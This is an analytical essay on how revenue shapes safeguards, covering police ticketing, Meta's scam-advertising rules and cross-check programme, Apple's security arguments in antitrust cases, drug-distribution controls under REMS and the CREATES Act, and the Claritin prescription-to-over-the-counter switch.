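*Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) separates a city's need for money from its ability to keep ticket revenue. Cities in Indiana learn how much property tax they can collect only after they have finished their budgets, and some have received up to 48% less than they planned. A city with its own court keeps a large part of its ticket revenue, while elsewhere the money goes to the county and the state. Police wrote more tickets after a shortfall only in cities that could keep the revenue. The model predicts this result,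 since an enforcer has no reason to tighten a restriction that earns it nothing.

The extra Indiana tickets went to white drivers and to people with higher incomes, who were more likely to pay. For each one per cent increase in a city's revenue need, judges also waited three fewer days before suspending the licence of someone who hadn't paid.

*Red ink in the rearview mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) found that North Carolina counties issued significantly more traffic tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but no fewer after it rose. The counties seem to have tightened enforcement to raise money and then kept it tight. Officials may instead have kept the stricter policy because they saw fewer crashes.

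### Meta's rules for suspected scammers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising. In late 2025 Reuters published a series of articles by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer organization has republished the articles.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Probable scammers who scored lower could keep buying advertisements at a higher price. The match with the 0.95 in the model is a coincidence, but the incentive is the same.

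A 95% threshold is right for society only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. A wrongful ban can do serious damage, especially to a small business that finds most of its customers on Facebook, but a fraudulent advertiser can also do great harm. In March 2025 American prosecutors said the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud that drew in victims through Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

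If Meta's scores are accurate, 80 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 80% are frauds, and under this rule Meta would have kept all 100 as customers. Meta would also block a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, and some of the biggest spenders kept their accounts after more than 500 strikes.

Meta's staff produced several estimates of the money involved, which measure different things:

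- In late 2024 they projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The total includes illegal casinos and banned medical products.
- They estimated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud.
- They put the revenue from these higher-risk advertisements alone at about $7 billion a year.

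The last two figures imply that Meta earned about a tenth of a cent each time it showed somebody one of these advertisements. The scammers must have taken more than that from their victims per showing, on average, or they would have had no reason to keep buying. So the harm was probably larger than Meta's income from the advertisements, even without counting the victims' distress.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025.

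Journalists who rely on leaked documents see only what their sources choose to pass on. But Stone didn't deny the 95% rule in the statements Reuters printed, and Meta could settle the argument about the 10% by publishing its corrected figure.

### A limit on lost revenue

In February 2025 Meta set out how much revenue its enforcement work could cost. According to the documents, during the first half of that year the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

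Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. The allowance would have let the team remove about 4% of them. Honest advertisements blocked by mistake also counted against the allowance, so each mistake left less room to remove real scams.

A limit of this kind prevents the threshold from changing with the harm. In the model, even a selfish firm becomes stricter when *H* rises, because it bears some of the harm. A team that has used up its allowance can't become stricter, however certain it is of a fraud and however much the victims stand to lose. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, but the manager's wording suggests that at least some staff treated it as one.

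The documents also indicate how much of the harm Meta expected to pay for. Staff anticipated regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion. In a November 2024 document, a staff member wrote that the $3.5 billion from six months of legally risky advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document records that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

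Meta did plan to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. Managers worried that a faster reduction would disrupt the company's financial forecasts.

### Charging scammers more

Meta sells its advertising space by auction. Before the bidding, its systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud. From 2024, suspected scammers who scored below the threshold for a ban had to pay more to win an auction. Meta called this a "penalty bid". It is a charge for risky conduct, like a car insurer's surcharge after a crash.

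Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. In the months after the change, he said, tests showed a fall in scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue. The fall in revenue counts in Meta's favour, because a penalty designed to get more money from scammers should have raised revenue.

The figures are Meta's own, though, and Stone didn't say how far the reports fell. User reports are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because people who get no answer may stop reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages.

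The penalty probably did some good compared with doing nothing, since a surcharge drives some scammers away, but it let Meta keep part of the money that a ban would have given up. In the model, a surcharge adds to *m*, the amount the firm earns by letting an advertisement run, so the remaining scammers become more profitable to keep. If the ordinary fee is 0.2, the firm bans an advertiser once the probability of fraud reaches about 0.74. Adding a surcharge of 0.2 for suspects raises that threshold to 0.95.

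It also takes money from honest advertisers who look suspicious, and none of it goes to the victims. A scammer who makes a large profit on each victim may be able to afford it more easily than a small shop.

Beijing Tengze Technology was one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers worldwide. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's advertisements broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices instead of banning it, and said it later cut ties. When Reuters visited the town where the firm's headquarters was registered, it found that the address did not exist on what was a residential street in the mountains.

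### The crackdown in China

Chinese companies can't advertise on Facebook at home, but they spent more than $18 billion in 2024 to reach Meta's users elsewhere. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

Meta then asked the team to pause. A document from late 2024 attributes this to a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the banned share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

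Regardless of what Zuckerberg said, Meta had shown that it could halve the problem within months using methods it already had, so poor detection can't explain all of the fraud that returned. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in the previous month. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies behind the accounts, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

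This exchange is better evidence than the size of Meta's scam revenue, because a company could earn billions from fraud just because fraud is hard to detect. Here the staff had already found the advertisements, and they gave lost revenue as the reason for not acting against the agencies that placed them.

### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta could also reduce fraud by checking every advertiser's identity. Google began doing this in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that universal checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, according to *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a further Reuters investigation carried by Interaksyon. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, a 4.8% loss would be nearly $8 billion a year.

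Meta chose what staff called a "reactive only" approach, checking all advertisers only where the law required it. According to the documents, Meta could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks.

Meta was also selling a form of verification. Businesses could pay up to $349.99 a month for a badge confirming their identity, better customer support and protection against impersonators. Managers feared that sales would shrink if Meta checked everybody. Earning money from this safeguard therefore gave Meta a reason not to extend it to everyone.

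After Meta was slow to comply with a 2023 law on financial advertisements, Taiwan's government extended the verification requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. The model predicts this effect when a firm has to bear more of the harm.

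Meta's own tests in places with compulsory checks found that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported a fall of 96%, but its figure covers only investment scams and a longer period. It also reflects other measures, including a government system that scans advertisements on Meta's platform.

But some of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. A government that tightens the threshold only at home may therefore be protecting its citizens partly by shifting scam advertisements to people in other countries.

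Stone told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools. He denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation. He also said that 70% of its revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified. The documents put that share at 55% for 2024.

Meta took a different approach in Japan, where officials were judging its progress by searching its public library of advertisements. Staff found out which search terms people used, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. They wrote that they wanted problem advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone said this wasn't misleading because Meta was removing the scams from its platforms as well. The deletions protected some users but also made the search results a poor guide to how much fraud remained. Japan didn't introduce compulsory checks.

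### Regulators and courts

Two US senators responded to the first Reuters article by asking federal regulators to investigate. In December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and profiting from scams. Meta said it strongly disagreed. In 2026 three users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams also sued Meta (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, September 2026). Rhode Island sued that October, alleging that Meta both profited from scam advertisements and helped to create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

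The European Union may be able to impose a larger penalty. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission accused Meta of failing to assess the risk of scam advertisements properly and of not learning from experience (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). It wants better checks on advertisers and easier ways to report scams (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*) and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

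If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. That is more than the $7 billion a year that Meta's staff attributed to the riskiest scam advertisements, and about ten times the penalties they had expected.

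## How revenue shapes what a safeguard covers

A large fine may make Meta act on weaker suspicion, but revenue can also influence which advertisers, products and uses a rule applies to.

An operator may extend a safeguard with a real purpose to block uses that threaten its income. In the earlier model, a company that earned 0.5 for each blocked request did best by blocking everything. If it earns 0.5 only for blocking requests that would help a competitor, it will block all of those, however safe they are, and treat the rest normally. AI companies that forbid customers to build rival models invite the suspicion that they are doing this. The sign is that, of two uses with about the same risk, the safeguard blocks only the one that would cost the operator money.

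An operator may also exempt its most valuable customers, as Meta did when it let some of its biggest advertisers keep their accounts after more than 500 strikes. The sign of this is that the operator applies the safeguard to one customer but exempts another who poses about the same risk and brings in more revenue.

Both signs depend on the risks being similar. A hospital can buy drugs that a member of the public can't, and it spends far more, but it also has trained staff and locked cupboards, which lower the risk.

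### Apple's "elastic shield"

In March 2024 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in smartphones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Apple uses privacy and security as an "elastic shield", stretching or contracting it to suit its financial interests. It offers several examples:

- Mac owners can install software straight from its developer, without going through an Apple store and without the developer paying Apple's store fees. The complaint says Macs are still safe, so Apple's tighter control of the iPhone must go well beyond what safety needs.
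- Apple lets companies and public bodies run their own selected app stores on employees' iPhones, but doesn't let ordinary customers choose another store.
- Texts from iPhones to Android phones travel unencrypted, although Apple could let its users send encrypted ones.
- Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, although Apple recognises that other search engines protect privacy better.
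- Apple enforces its rules selectively, and gives some developers special permissions when that benefits Apple.

The comparison with the Mac is evidence that the safeguard has been stretched only if Macs and iPhones face similar dangers, which Apple disputes. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, testified in 2021 that the Mac had a level of malware Apple didn't find acceptable. Phones also hold more personal information, including their owners' location. Employers' app stores are a weak comparison too, because employers usually have technical staff who manage the phones.

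In the texting and Google examples, Apple allegedly left out protections where they would have cost it money. Google's payments fit the exemption mechanism fairly well, since a valuable partner gets a place that a strict privacy rule would deny it. But most iPhone owners might choose Google anyway, and a company can care about privacy but still care more about several billion dollars.

Apple's *Answer to First Amended Complaint* (2025) denies the allegations, saying that its conduct promotes competition, that it has no smartphone monopoly, and that the law doesn't require it to design the iPhone as its rivals might prefer. MacRumors' *Apple Argues DoJ Lawsuit Could Set 'Dangerous Precedent' for Tech Design* (2025) quotes Apple's argument that redesigning the iPhone to suit those rivals could leave customers with less secure and less private phones. Apple also says the case is mainly about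 a few large companies free-riding on its technology.

No court has decided who is right. Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it should be free to design its own products with security in mind. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the judge refused, treating Apple's reasons as factual disputes that need evidence. In July 2026 the two sides were in early settlement talks, after Apple had made several offers that year (The Irish Times, *Apple in early settlement talks with US justice department over antitrust case*, 2026). By October they were at an impasse over collecting documents (AppleInsider, *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection*, 2026).

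### The payment links in Epic v. Apple

In a separate case, courts rejected one of Apple's security arguments. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020. Apple takes up to 30% of spending on digital goods inside iPhone apps, and it banned developers from including buttons or links to cheaper ways to pay.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Apple keep requiring its own payment system for purchases inside apps. In 2023 an appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple to control how apps reach the iPhone. But Gonzalez Rogers had found that Apple's ban on links to other payment options kept customers from making informed choices, which broke California's unfair competition law, and she ordered Apple to allow the links.

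Apple considered two ways of complying. It could charge no commission on purchases made through links but restrict how the links looked and where they appeared, or it could drop most of those restrictions and charge 27%. In January 2024 it introduced both the restrictions and the 27% commission. According to the appeals court's later opinion, *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), a developer paid Apple $3 on a $10 purchase inside an app. If the purchase was made through a link, the developer paid Apple $2.70 and also had to process the payment, which Apple knew cost more than the 30 cents saved. The trial court found no evidence that any developer had used links on those terms.

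The restrictions on links are a better test of scope than the commission, because Apple defended them as protecting users' privacy and security. Anyone who tapped a link saw a warning in which Apple disclaimed responsibility for how private or secure a web purchase would be. Such a warning could be useful, because people type their card numbers into fraudulent websites and Apple can't vouch for every shop on the internet.

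Apple required a warning when an app sent customers to an outside company to pay for digital goods, but not for physical goods, on which Apple earns no commission. The risk of card fraud is much the same whether someone is buying trainers or a costume for a game character. Apple also banned links for digital purchases that would log the customer in automatically, saying they could pass on private information, but it let developers use such links for other purposes. In both cases, Apple applied the stricter rule to the use that threatened its income.

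The court also had more direct evidence of Apple's reasons. Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary", and discussed how to make the warning scarier. They also calculated how many customers would have to abandon a purchase partway through before links stopped being worthwhile for developers. An Apple witness testified that he could think of no reason for the rule against visible buttons except to stifle competition.

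Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and found that the privacy and security reasons it gave for its rules on payment links were a pretext. The appeals court upheld the contempt ruling that December. Judge Smith saw no clear error in the finding of pretext, though he added that Apple's reasons were irrelevant to whether it had disobeyed the order. The pretext finding doesn't extend to Apple's security measures in general.

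The appeals court's ruling still lets Apple protect customers with a neutral message saying that they are leaving for another company's site. The court also decided that Gonzalez Rogers went too far in banning all commissions on purchases through links. Apple can charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to handing the customer over, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A fee limited to costs gives Apple little reason to cover more purchases than it needs to.

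The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). In its petition, Apple (2026) argued that a court can find contempt only when an order clearly forbids the precise conduct, and that the original order didn't mention commissions. The justices will hear arguments on 11 January 2027 (Indie Tooling, 2026, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*). In November 2026, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

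Apple currently collects nothing on purchases through links in the United States. In August it asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a 15% commission, with lower rates of 10% and 5% for some developers, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. She hasn't yet set a rate. The Supreme Court could rule for Apple without deciding whether the company's security reasons were genuine, because the question before it is how specific an order has to be.

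### Thalidomide and the missing samples

The controls on thalidomide are among the best justified of any safeguard. Around 1960, women who took thalidomide for morning sickness gave birth to thousands of babies with missing or shortened limbs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, tightly controlled who got it. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Celgene later put similar controls on two related drugs, Revlimid and Pomalyst, which treat a cancer of the bone marrow.

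Since 2007 the FDA has had general powers to require such programmes, called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies, or REMS. Only some of them restrict distribution. Those that do can also keep out cheaper copies of the drug, in the following way:

1. A company that wants to sell a generic version must show that its product delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate as the brand. To do this it gives both versions to volunteers, so it needs a supply of the brand-name drug.
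2. For most medicines, it buys the supply from a wholesaler. A drug with restricted distribution isn't on open sale, so the generic company has to ask the brand's maker.
3. The maker refuses, or keeps asking for more assurances, and says that the safety programme forbids it to supply anyone outside the programme.
4. Without samples, the generic company can't run the comparison. Without the comparison, it can't complete its application to the FDA.
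5. The brand keeps its monopoly until someone gives way, even if its patents have expired or wouldn't have survived a challenge.

Even after a generic company got past these obstacles, the brand's maker could delay it further by dragging out negotiations over the safety programme. The law used to require the brand and the generic to share a single programme unless the FDA granted a waiver.

The generic manufacturer Mylan said it asked Celgene for samples of thalidomide in 2004 and of Revlimid in 2009. It never got them and sued in 2014. Celgene said it had safety concerns and no duty to help a competitor. The safety concerns had some basis, because if a volunteer in Mylan's study had given birth to an injured child, Celgene would have had good reason to fear a lawsuit and another thalidomide scandal.

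But a study of this kind involves a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, and the company running it can exclude anyone who might become pregnant. Celgene's ordinary patients took the drug at home for months. The restriction therefore blocked a use that was probably less dangerous than the one the programme existed to allow. Congress had foreseen the problem, and the 2007 law prohibited companies from using these restrictions to block or delay a generic. The FDA was also willing to review a study's safety plan and tell the brand's maker that supplying samples wouldn't violate the programme's rules. But it couldn't force the maker to supply them.

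Celgene had also patented methods of running its safety programme, so a generic company that copied the programme closely could be sued for infringement. A tribunal at the US patent office ruled in 2016 that nearly all the patent claims it reviewed were too obvious to patent, and an appeals court agreed in 2019.

Celgene paid Mylan $62 million to settle the case in 2019. Revlimid had brought in about $9.7 billion worldwide the year before, so the payment was worth less than three days of sales.

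A closed distribution system can be profitable even without a safety programme. Daraprim, an old treatment for a parasitic infection, had no REMS, but Martin Shkreli's company restricted who could buy it, which made samples hard to get, and raised the price to $750 a pill in 2015. In 2022 a federal judge found that Shkreli had illegally blocked generic competition. The case doesn't prove anything about Celgene's motives.

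### What the CREATES Act changed

The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, lets a generic company sue a brand-name drug's maker for samples. The maker generally has 31 days to supply enough of the drug on ordinary commercial terms. If it fails to do so without a legitimate reason, a court can order it to deliver the samples and pay up to the revenue it earned from the drug during the delay. For a medicine with restricted distribution, the generic company must first get the FDA to approve its plans for handling the drug safely. The law also made it easier for a generic company to run its own safety programme if it protects patients equally well.

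In the model's terms, the penalty can cancel what the company gains by blocking. The law also takes the decision about whether a study is safe away from the company and gives it to an agency that earns nothing from Revlimid. The safety programme stays in place, and patients still take the pregnancy tests.

It's harder to say how much sooner generics have arrived. The Congressional Budget Office predicted that the law would save the federal government between $3 billion and $4 billion over ten years, but it made that estimate before the law passed. The number of lawsuits wouldn't settle the question either, because a low number could mean that the threat of a lawsuit is working or that generic companies have decided suing isn't worth the trouble.

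Revlimid is a poor test because, although getting samples was one obstacle, patents determined when patients could buy a cheaper version. The Indian company Natco managed to apply for approval of a generic in 2010, nine years before the act. Celgene sued over its patents, and the settlement allowed limited sales from March 2022 and unlimited sales only from the end of January 2026. Estimates that attribute the whole cost of a late generic to restricted distribution will tend to be too high.

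### Meta's extra reviews for important accounts

Meta normally removes a post from Facebook or Instagram once its systems or reviewers decide it breaks the rules. Under a programme called cross-check, posts from selected accounts stayed up while further reviewers looked at them. *The Wall Street Journal* described the programme in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. According to an estimate in one internal summary, people had viewed rule-breaking posts from these accounts more than 16 billion times before Meta removed the posts.

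Meta then asked its Oversight Board for advice. The board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's content decisions and are paid through a trust that Meta funds. In an opinion published in December 2022, the board found that reviews under cross-check took more than five days on average. The average was 12 days in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post had waited 222 days.

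The lists included politicians, journalists and what Meta called business partners, such as celebrities and companies that brought in money. Meta told the board that cross-check helped it respect human rights, but the board concluded that the programme "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns".

The footballer Neymar was on the lists. In 2019 he posted, without consent, intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. The post stayed up for more than a day and reached about 56 million people. Under its rules, Meta would ordinarily have disabled his account, but it only removed the post. In 2021 it announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook. Nobody has shown that the prospect of a deal influenced the earlier decision, but he was valuable to the company.

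Meta defended cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes. The company attempted to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even if 99% of those attempts were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day, and would sometimes remove a news report from a war zone or a government's flood warning. The board accepted that Meta needed some system for catching such mistakes.

The formula for the best threshold, *B* / (*B* + *H*), helps show the limits of this defence. If an account has a thousand times the usual audience, removing a harmless post by mistake does about a thousand times as much damage, and so does leaving up a harmful one. *B* and *H* grow in proportion, so the threshold stays the same. Because both kinds of error do more damage, extra review is justified for famous accounts. But that doesn't justify leaving every suspect post up in the meantime, when it is likely to be spreading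 fastest.

Meta's defence also doesn't explain why the lists should favour business partners. An unknown person filming a massacre may have a stronger claim to a second review than a drinks company. Meta gave the board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its ordinary process, so it was poorly placed to prove that defence.

Meta had already begun to widen the second review in 2021, using software to pick out posts from any account. The board made 32 recommendations, including hiding the most serious suspected violations during a review and separating accounts that matter for human rights from those that matter for business. In March 2023 Meta agreed to follow 26 fully or in part. It refused to publicly label the accounts on its lists. Labels would have let outsiders compare similar posts from listed and unlisted accounts to check for the sign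 of exemption.

### What scope alone can reveal

A careful person would often choose a broad rule. When a danger is new, nobody knows which uses are safe, and attackers can try to exploit each exception. Anthropic's first limits on biology requests, for example, covered almost the whole subject. It would have been impossible to tell from their scope alone whether Anthropic had set them out of caution or commercial interest.

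A broad rule is weak evidence that an operator is protecting its income, because cautious operators tend to write broad rules too. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a rule is as likely to come from caution as from concern for income. If 80% of cautious operators and 90% of income-driven ones would write a broad rule, seeing one raises the chance that income is behind it only from 50% to 53%. Treating two equally risky uses differently in a way that protects revenue is stronger evidence. If 10% of cautious operators and 60% of income-driven ones would do this, seeing it raises the chance from 50% to 86%. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of evidence doesn't depend on their exact values.

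The observer also has to choose the pairs fairly. A company like Apple has hundreds of rules, and some will be inconsistent by accident. The Justice Department picked its examples to win a lawsuit. A fairer test would choose pairs of similar uses before anyone knew how the company treated them, then count how many inconsistencies made the company money and how many cost it money. If the inconsistencies were accidental, about half should cost the company money, and the chance that nine or more out of ten would favour its income is about 1%.

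## Whether a profitable restriction outlasts its reason: prescription rules and drug schedules

Comparing two similar uses can show how broadly a restriction applies at one point in time. To learn whether revenue keeps the restriction in force, an observer has to follow it for years and see what happens after the danger changes.

In the earlier model, a company that earned money from each block kept blocking after the harm had fallen to zero. That company set its own threshold, but many of the longest-lived restrictions are laws, which only a government can repeal. In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock explained why a law can be hard to repeal even when the people it protects no longer make unusually large profits from it.

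### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than people elsewhere, yet would cost those in the industry a great deal if they ended.

Suppose, for example, that a city limits the number of taxi permits, and the shortage lets each owner earn $10,000 a year more than in an open market. If investors are content with a return of 5%, a permit will sell for $200,000, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. Owners who got their permits free when the scheme began gain that $200,000. A driver who later borrows $200,000 to buy one pays the extra $10,000 a year to the bank in interest and ends up no richer than a driver in a city without permits. If the city then abolishes the limit, the permits become worthless. Current owners bear that loss, including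 the driver who still owes the bank, while the original owners who profited may have retired long ago.

In the terms of Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, the price of the permit is the present value of the extra income. If an income of *A* a year will last another *n* years and investors want a return of *i*, that value is

*A* × (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*) / *i*

The permit in the example is worth about $77,000 with ten years left and about $9,500 with one year left. People who profit from a restriction with a known end date should therefore fight hard for it early and lose interest as the date approaches.

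In *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) thought New York was stuck in the trap. Abolishing its taxi permits would wipe out the savings of owner-drivers, and phasing them out might be little better, because nobody wants to buy an asset certain to lose value. Kay preferred a scheme from Dublin, which gave established operators new licences to sell to newcomers, compensating them for the extra competition. Even so, he concluded that the damage from restrictive licensing is irreversible.

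Dublin's history suggests that the trap makes a restriction hard, but not impossible, to remove. The Irish High Court ruled against the scheme in October 2000, and within weeks the government dropped the limit on taxi numbers, despite protests from licence holders.

Most safety restrictions don't come with a permit that people can buy and sell. But investors pay more for a company's shares if they expect a profitable restriction to last, and the company hires staff and borrows money on the same expectation.

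### Who decides that a medicine needs a prescription

American shops can sell over-the-counter medicines, such as aspirin, to anyone. Patients need a doctor's order for prescription-only medicines because they might otherwise misjudge their illness, take the wrong dose or miss a dangerous side effect.

Until 1951, manufacturers decided which of their drugs needed a prescription, and some sold over the counter what others sold only by prescription. Congress then let the FDA require a prescription for any drug that is unsafe without a doctor's supervision. Congress also told the agency to lift the requirement once it was no longer needed to protect public health (Krulwich 2003, *FDA Lacks Authority to Force Over-the-Counter Drug Switch*).

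The FDA is formally responsible for keeping this safeguard calibrated, but it has nearly always waited for the manufacturer to propose a new label and submit evidence that people can use the drug safely on their own. The FDA can also get it wrong when it acts alone. *The Effect on Social Welfare of a Switch of Second-Generation Antihistamines* (Shih, Prasad and Lute, 2002) mentions one such case from 1983, when the FDA itself moved the asthma drug metaproterenol over the counter. Doctors worried about its toxic effects, and the drug was back on prescription before the end of the year.

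A manufacturer can lose a lot of money by asking to switch a drug from prescription to over-the-counter sale. American insurers usually pay most of the price of a prescription drug and none of the price of an over-the-counter one. A patient who pays $10 towards an $85 prescription has little reason to care if the full price rises to $95. Shih and colleagues point out that this lets the manufacturer charge more than it could if patients paid the full price.

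Krulwich, a lawyer who opposed forced switches, called prescription requirements "a useful tool for differential pricing" and compared them with airline fares. He meant this as praise, because a company that controls how its drug reaches patients can offer discounts to poorer ones. People defending a safeguard rarely describe it so openly as a way to charge buyers different prices.

### Claritin

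Claritin, Schering-Plough's drug for hay fever and other allergies, used to require a prescription in the United States. The older antihistamines that shops sold without one were more likely to make people drowsy, which is dangerous for drivers.

In July 1998 the health insurer WellPoint, through its subsidiary Blue Cross of California, asked the FDA to make Claritin and its rivals Allegra and Zyrtec available over the counter. Baron (2001), in *Pharmaceutical Switching*, calls the move unprecedented. WellPoint stood to save about $45 million a year, because it wouldn't have to pay for drugs sold without a prescription and its customers would have to buy their own.

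In May 2001, a panel of 23 FDA advisers voted 19 to 4 to recommend switching Claritin and Zyrtec from prescription to over-the-counter sale, and 18 to 5 to recommend the same for Allegra, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Over-the-Counter Reclassification of Three Popular Allergy Drugs*. The three drugs had brought in $4.7 billion the year before.

Schering-Plough and Aventis, which made Allegra, objected on safety grounds. They wanted more research on whether people could diagnose their own allergies, and critics of the switch warned that some might really have asthma. That concern was serious because asthma can kill. But people could make the same mistake with the older pills, and the companies had no data showing that this had caused widespread problems. Canadians could already buy the drugs without a prescription, and WellPoint's chief pharmacist said this had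 caused no trouble.

The companies also said that lower prices would leave less money for developing new drugs. That may well be true, but it's a reason for high prices and has nothing to do with whether people with hay fever need to see a doctor.

The panel's vote wasn't binding, and the FDA had never switched a drug without its maker's cooperation. Senior FDA officials told reporters that the agency had the power to switch one anyway. Krulwich argued that it could only lift its own prescription requirement. The company could then keep selling the drug on prescription, he said, with a label explaining that the manufacturer required this and the FDA didn't. Many analysts shared his doubts and expected the companies to sue.

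The dispute over Claritin never got that far, because in March 2002 Schering-Plough itself asked for the switch. Ten months earlier, according to In Vivo's *Schering-Plough's About-Face On OTC Claritin*, the company had told the FDA that over-the-counter Claritin would be a "major health risk".

The biggest change in those ten months was in the company's business. Its main patent was due to expire in December 2002, so it had 19 months of protected sales left when the panel voted and 9 by March 2002. Claritin's worldwide sales were $3.1 billion a year, so the income at stake had fallen from at most $4.9 billion to at most $2.3 billion. Johnson & Johnson and American Home Products had also applied to sell copies over the counter, which could have shut Schering-Plough out of that market, according to The Herald's *Popular allergy medication to be sold over-the-counter*. In February the company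 had won approval for a successor, Clarinex, which it could keep selling by prescription.

The timing of Schering-Plough's change of position fits the end of the patent much better than the more innocent possible explanation, that the company came round to the advisers' view. A manufacturer may reasonably be more cautious than the FDA, because it has to pay if patients who treat themselves come to harm and sue. But if the advisers had persuaded Schering-Plough, it should have been just as ready to switch in the summer of 2001, straight after the vote.

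### What happened after the switch

The FDA approved Claritin for over-the-counter sale on 27 November 2002. KFF Health News' *FDA Approves Over-the-Counter Version of Allergy Drug Claritin* put the prescription price at about $85 a month, while PBS NewsHour's *Claritin Approved for Over-the-Counter Sales* (2002) put it at about $60. By April 2003, Claritin cost about $1 a pill and generic copies cost 65 to 80 cents, according to KFF Health News' *Over-the-Counter Sales of Claritin Affects Prescriptions, Prices*. At one pill a day, that is about $30 a month for the brand and $20 to $24 for a generic.

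We can't attribute the whole fall in price to the switch. Shih and colleagues had warned that, although earlier drugs also became cheaper after going over the counter, those switches usually came near the end of a patent, when generic competition would have cut prices anyway.

Uninsured patients clearly gained, but the result for insured patients depended on their plan. Someone who had paid $10 towards a prescription now paid more for Claritin, and some insurers raised the charge for Allegra and Zyrtec from $10 to between $35 and $50. However, the average prescription payment had been higher than Claritin's new shop price, according to Pink Sheet's *Loratadine OTC Switch Profitable For Payers And Consumers, Study Finds*.

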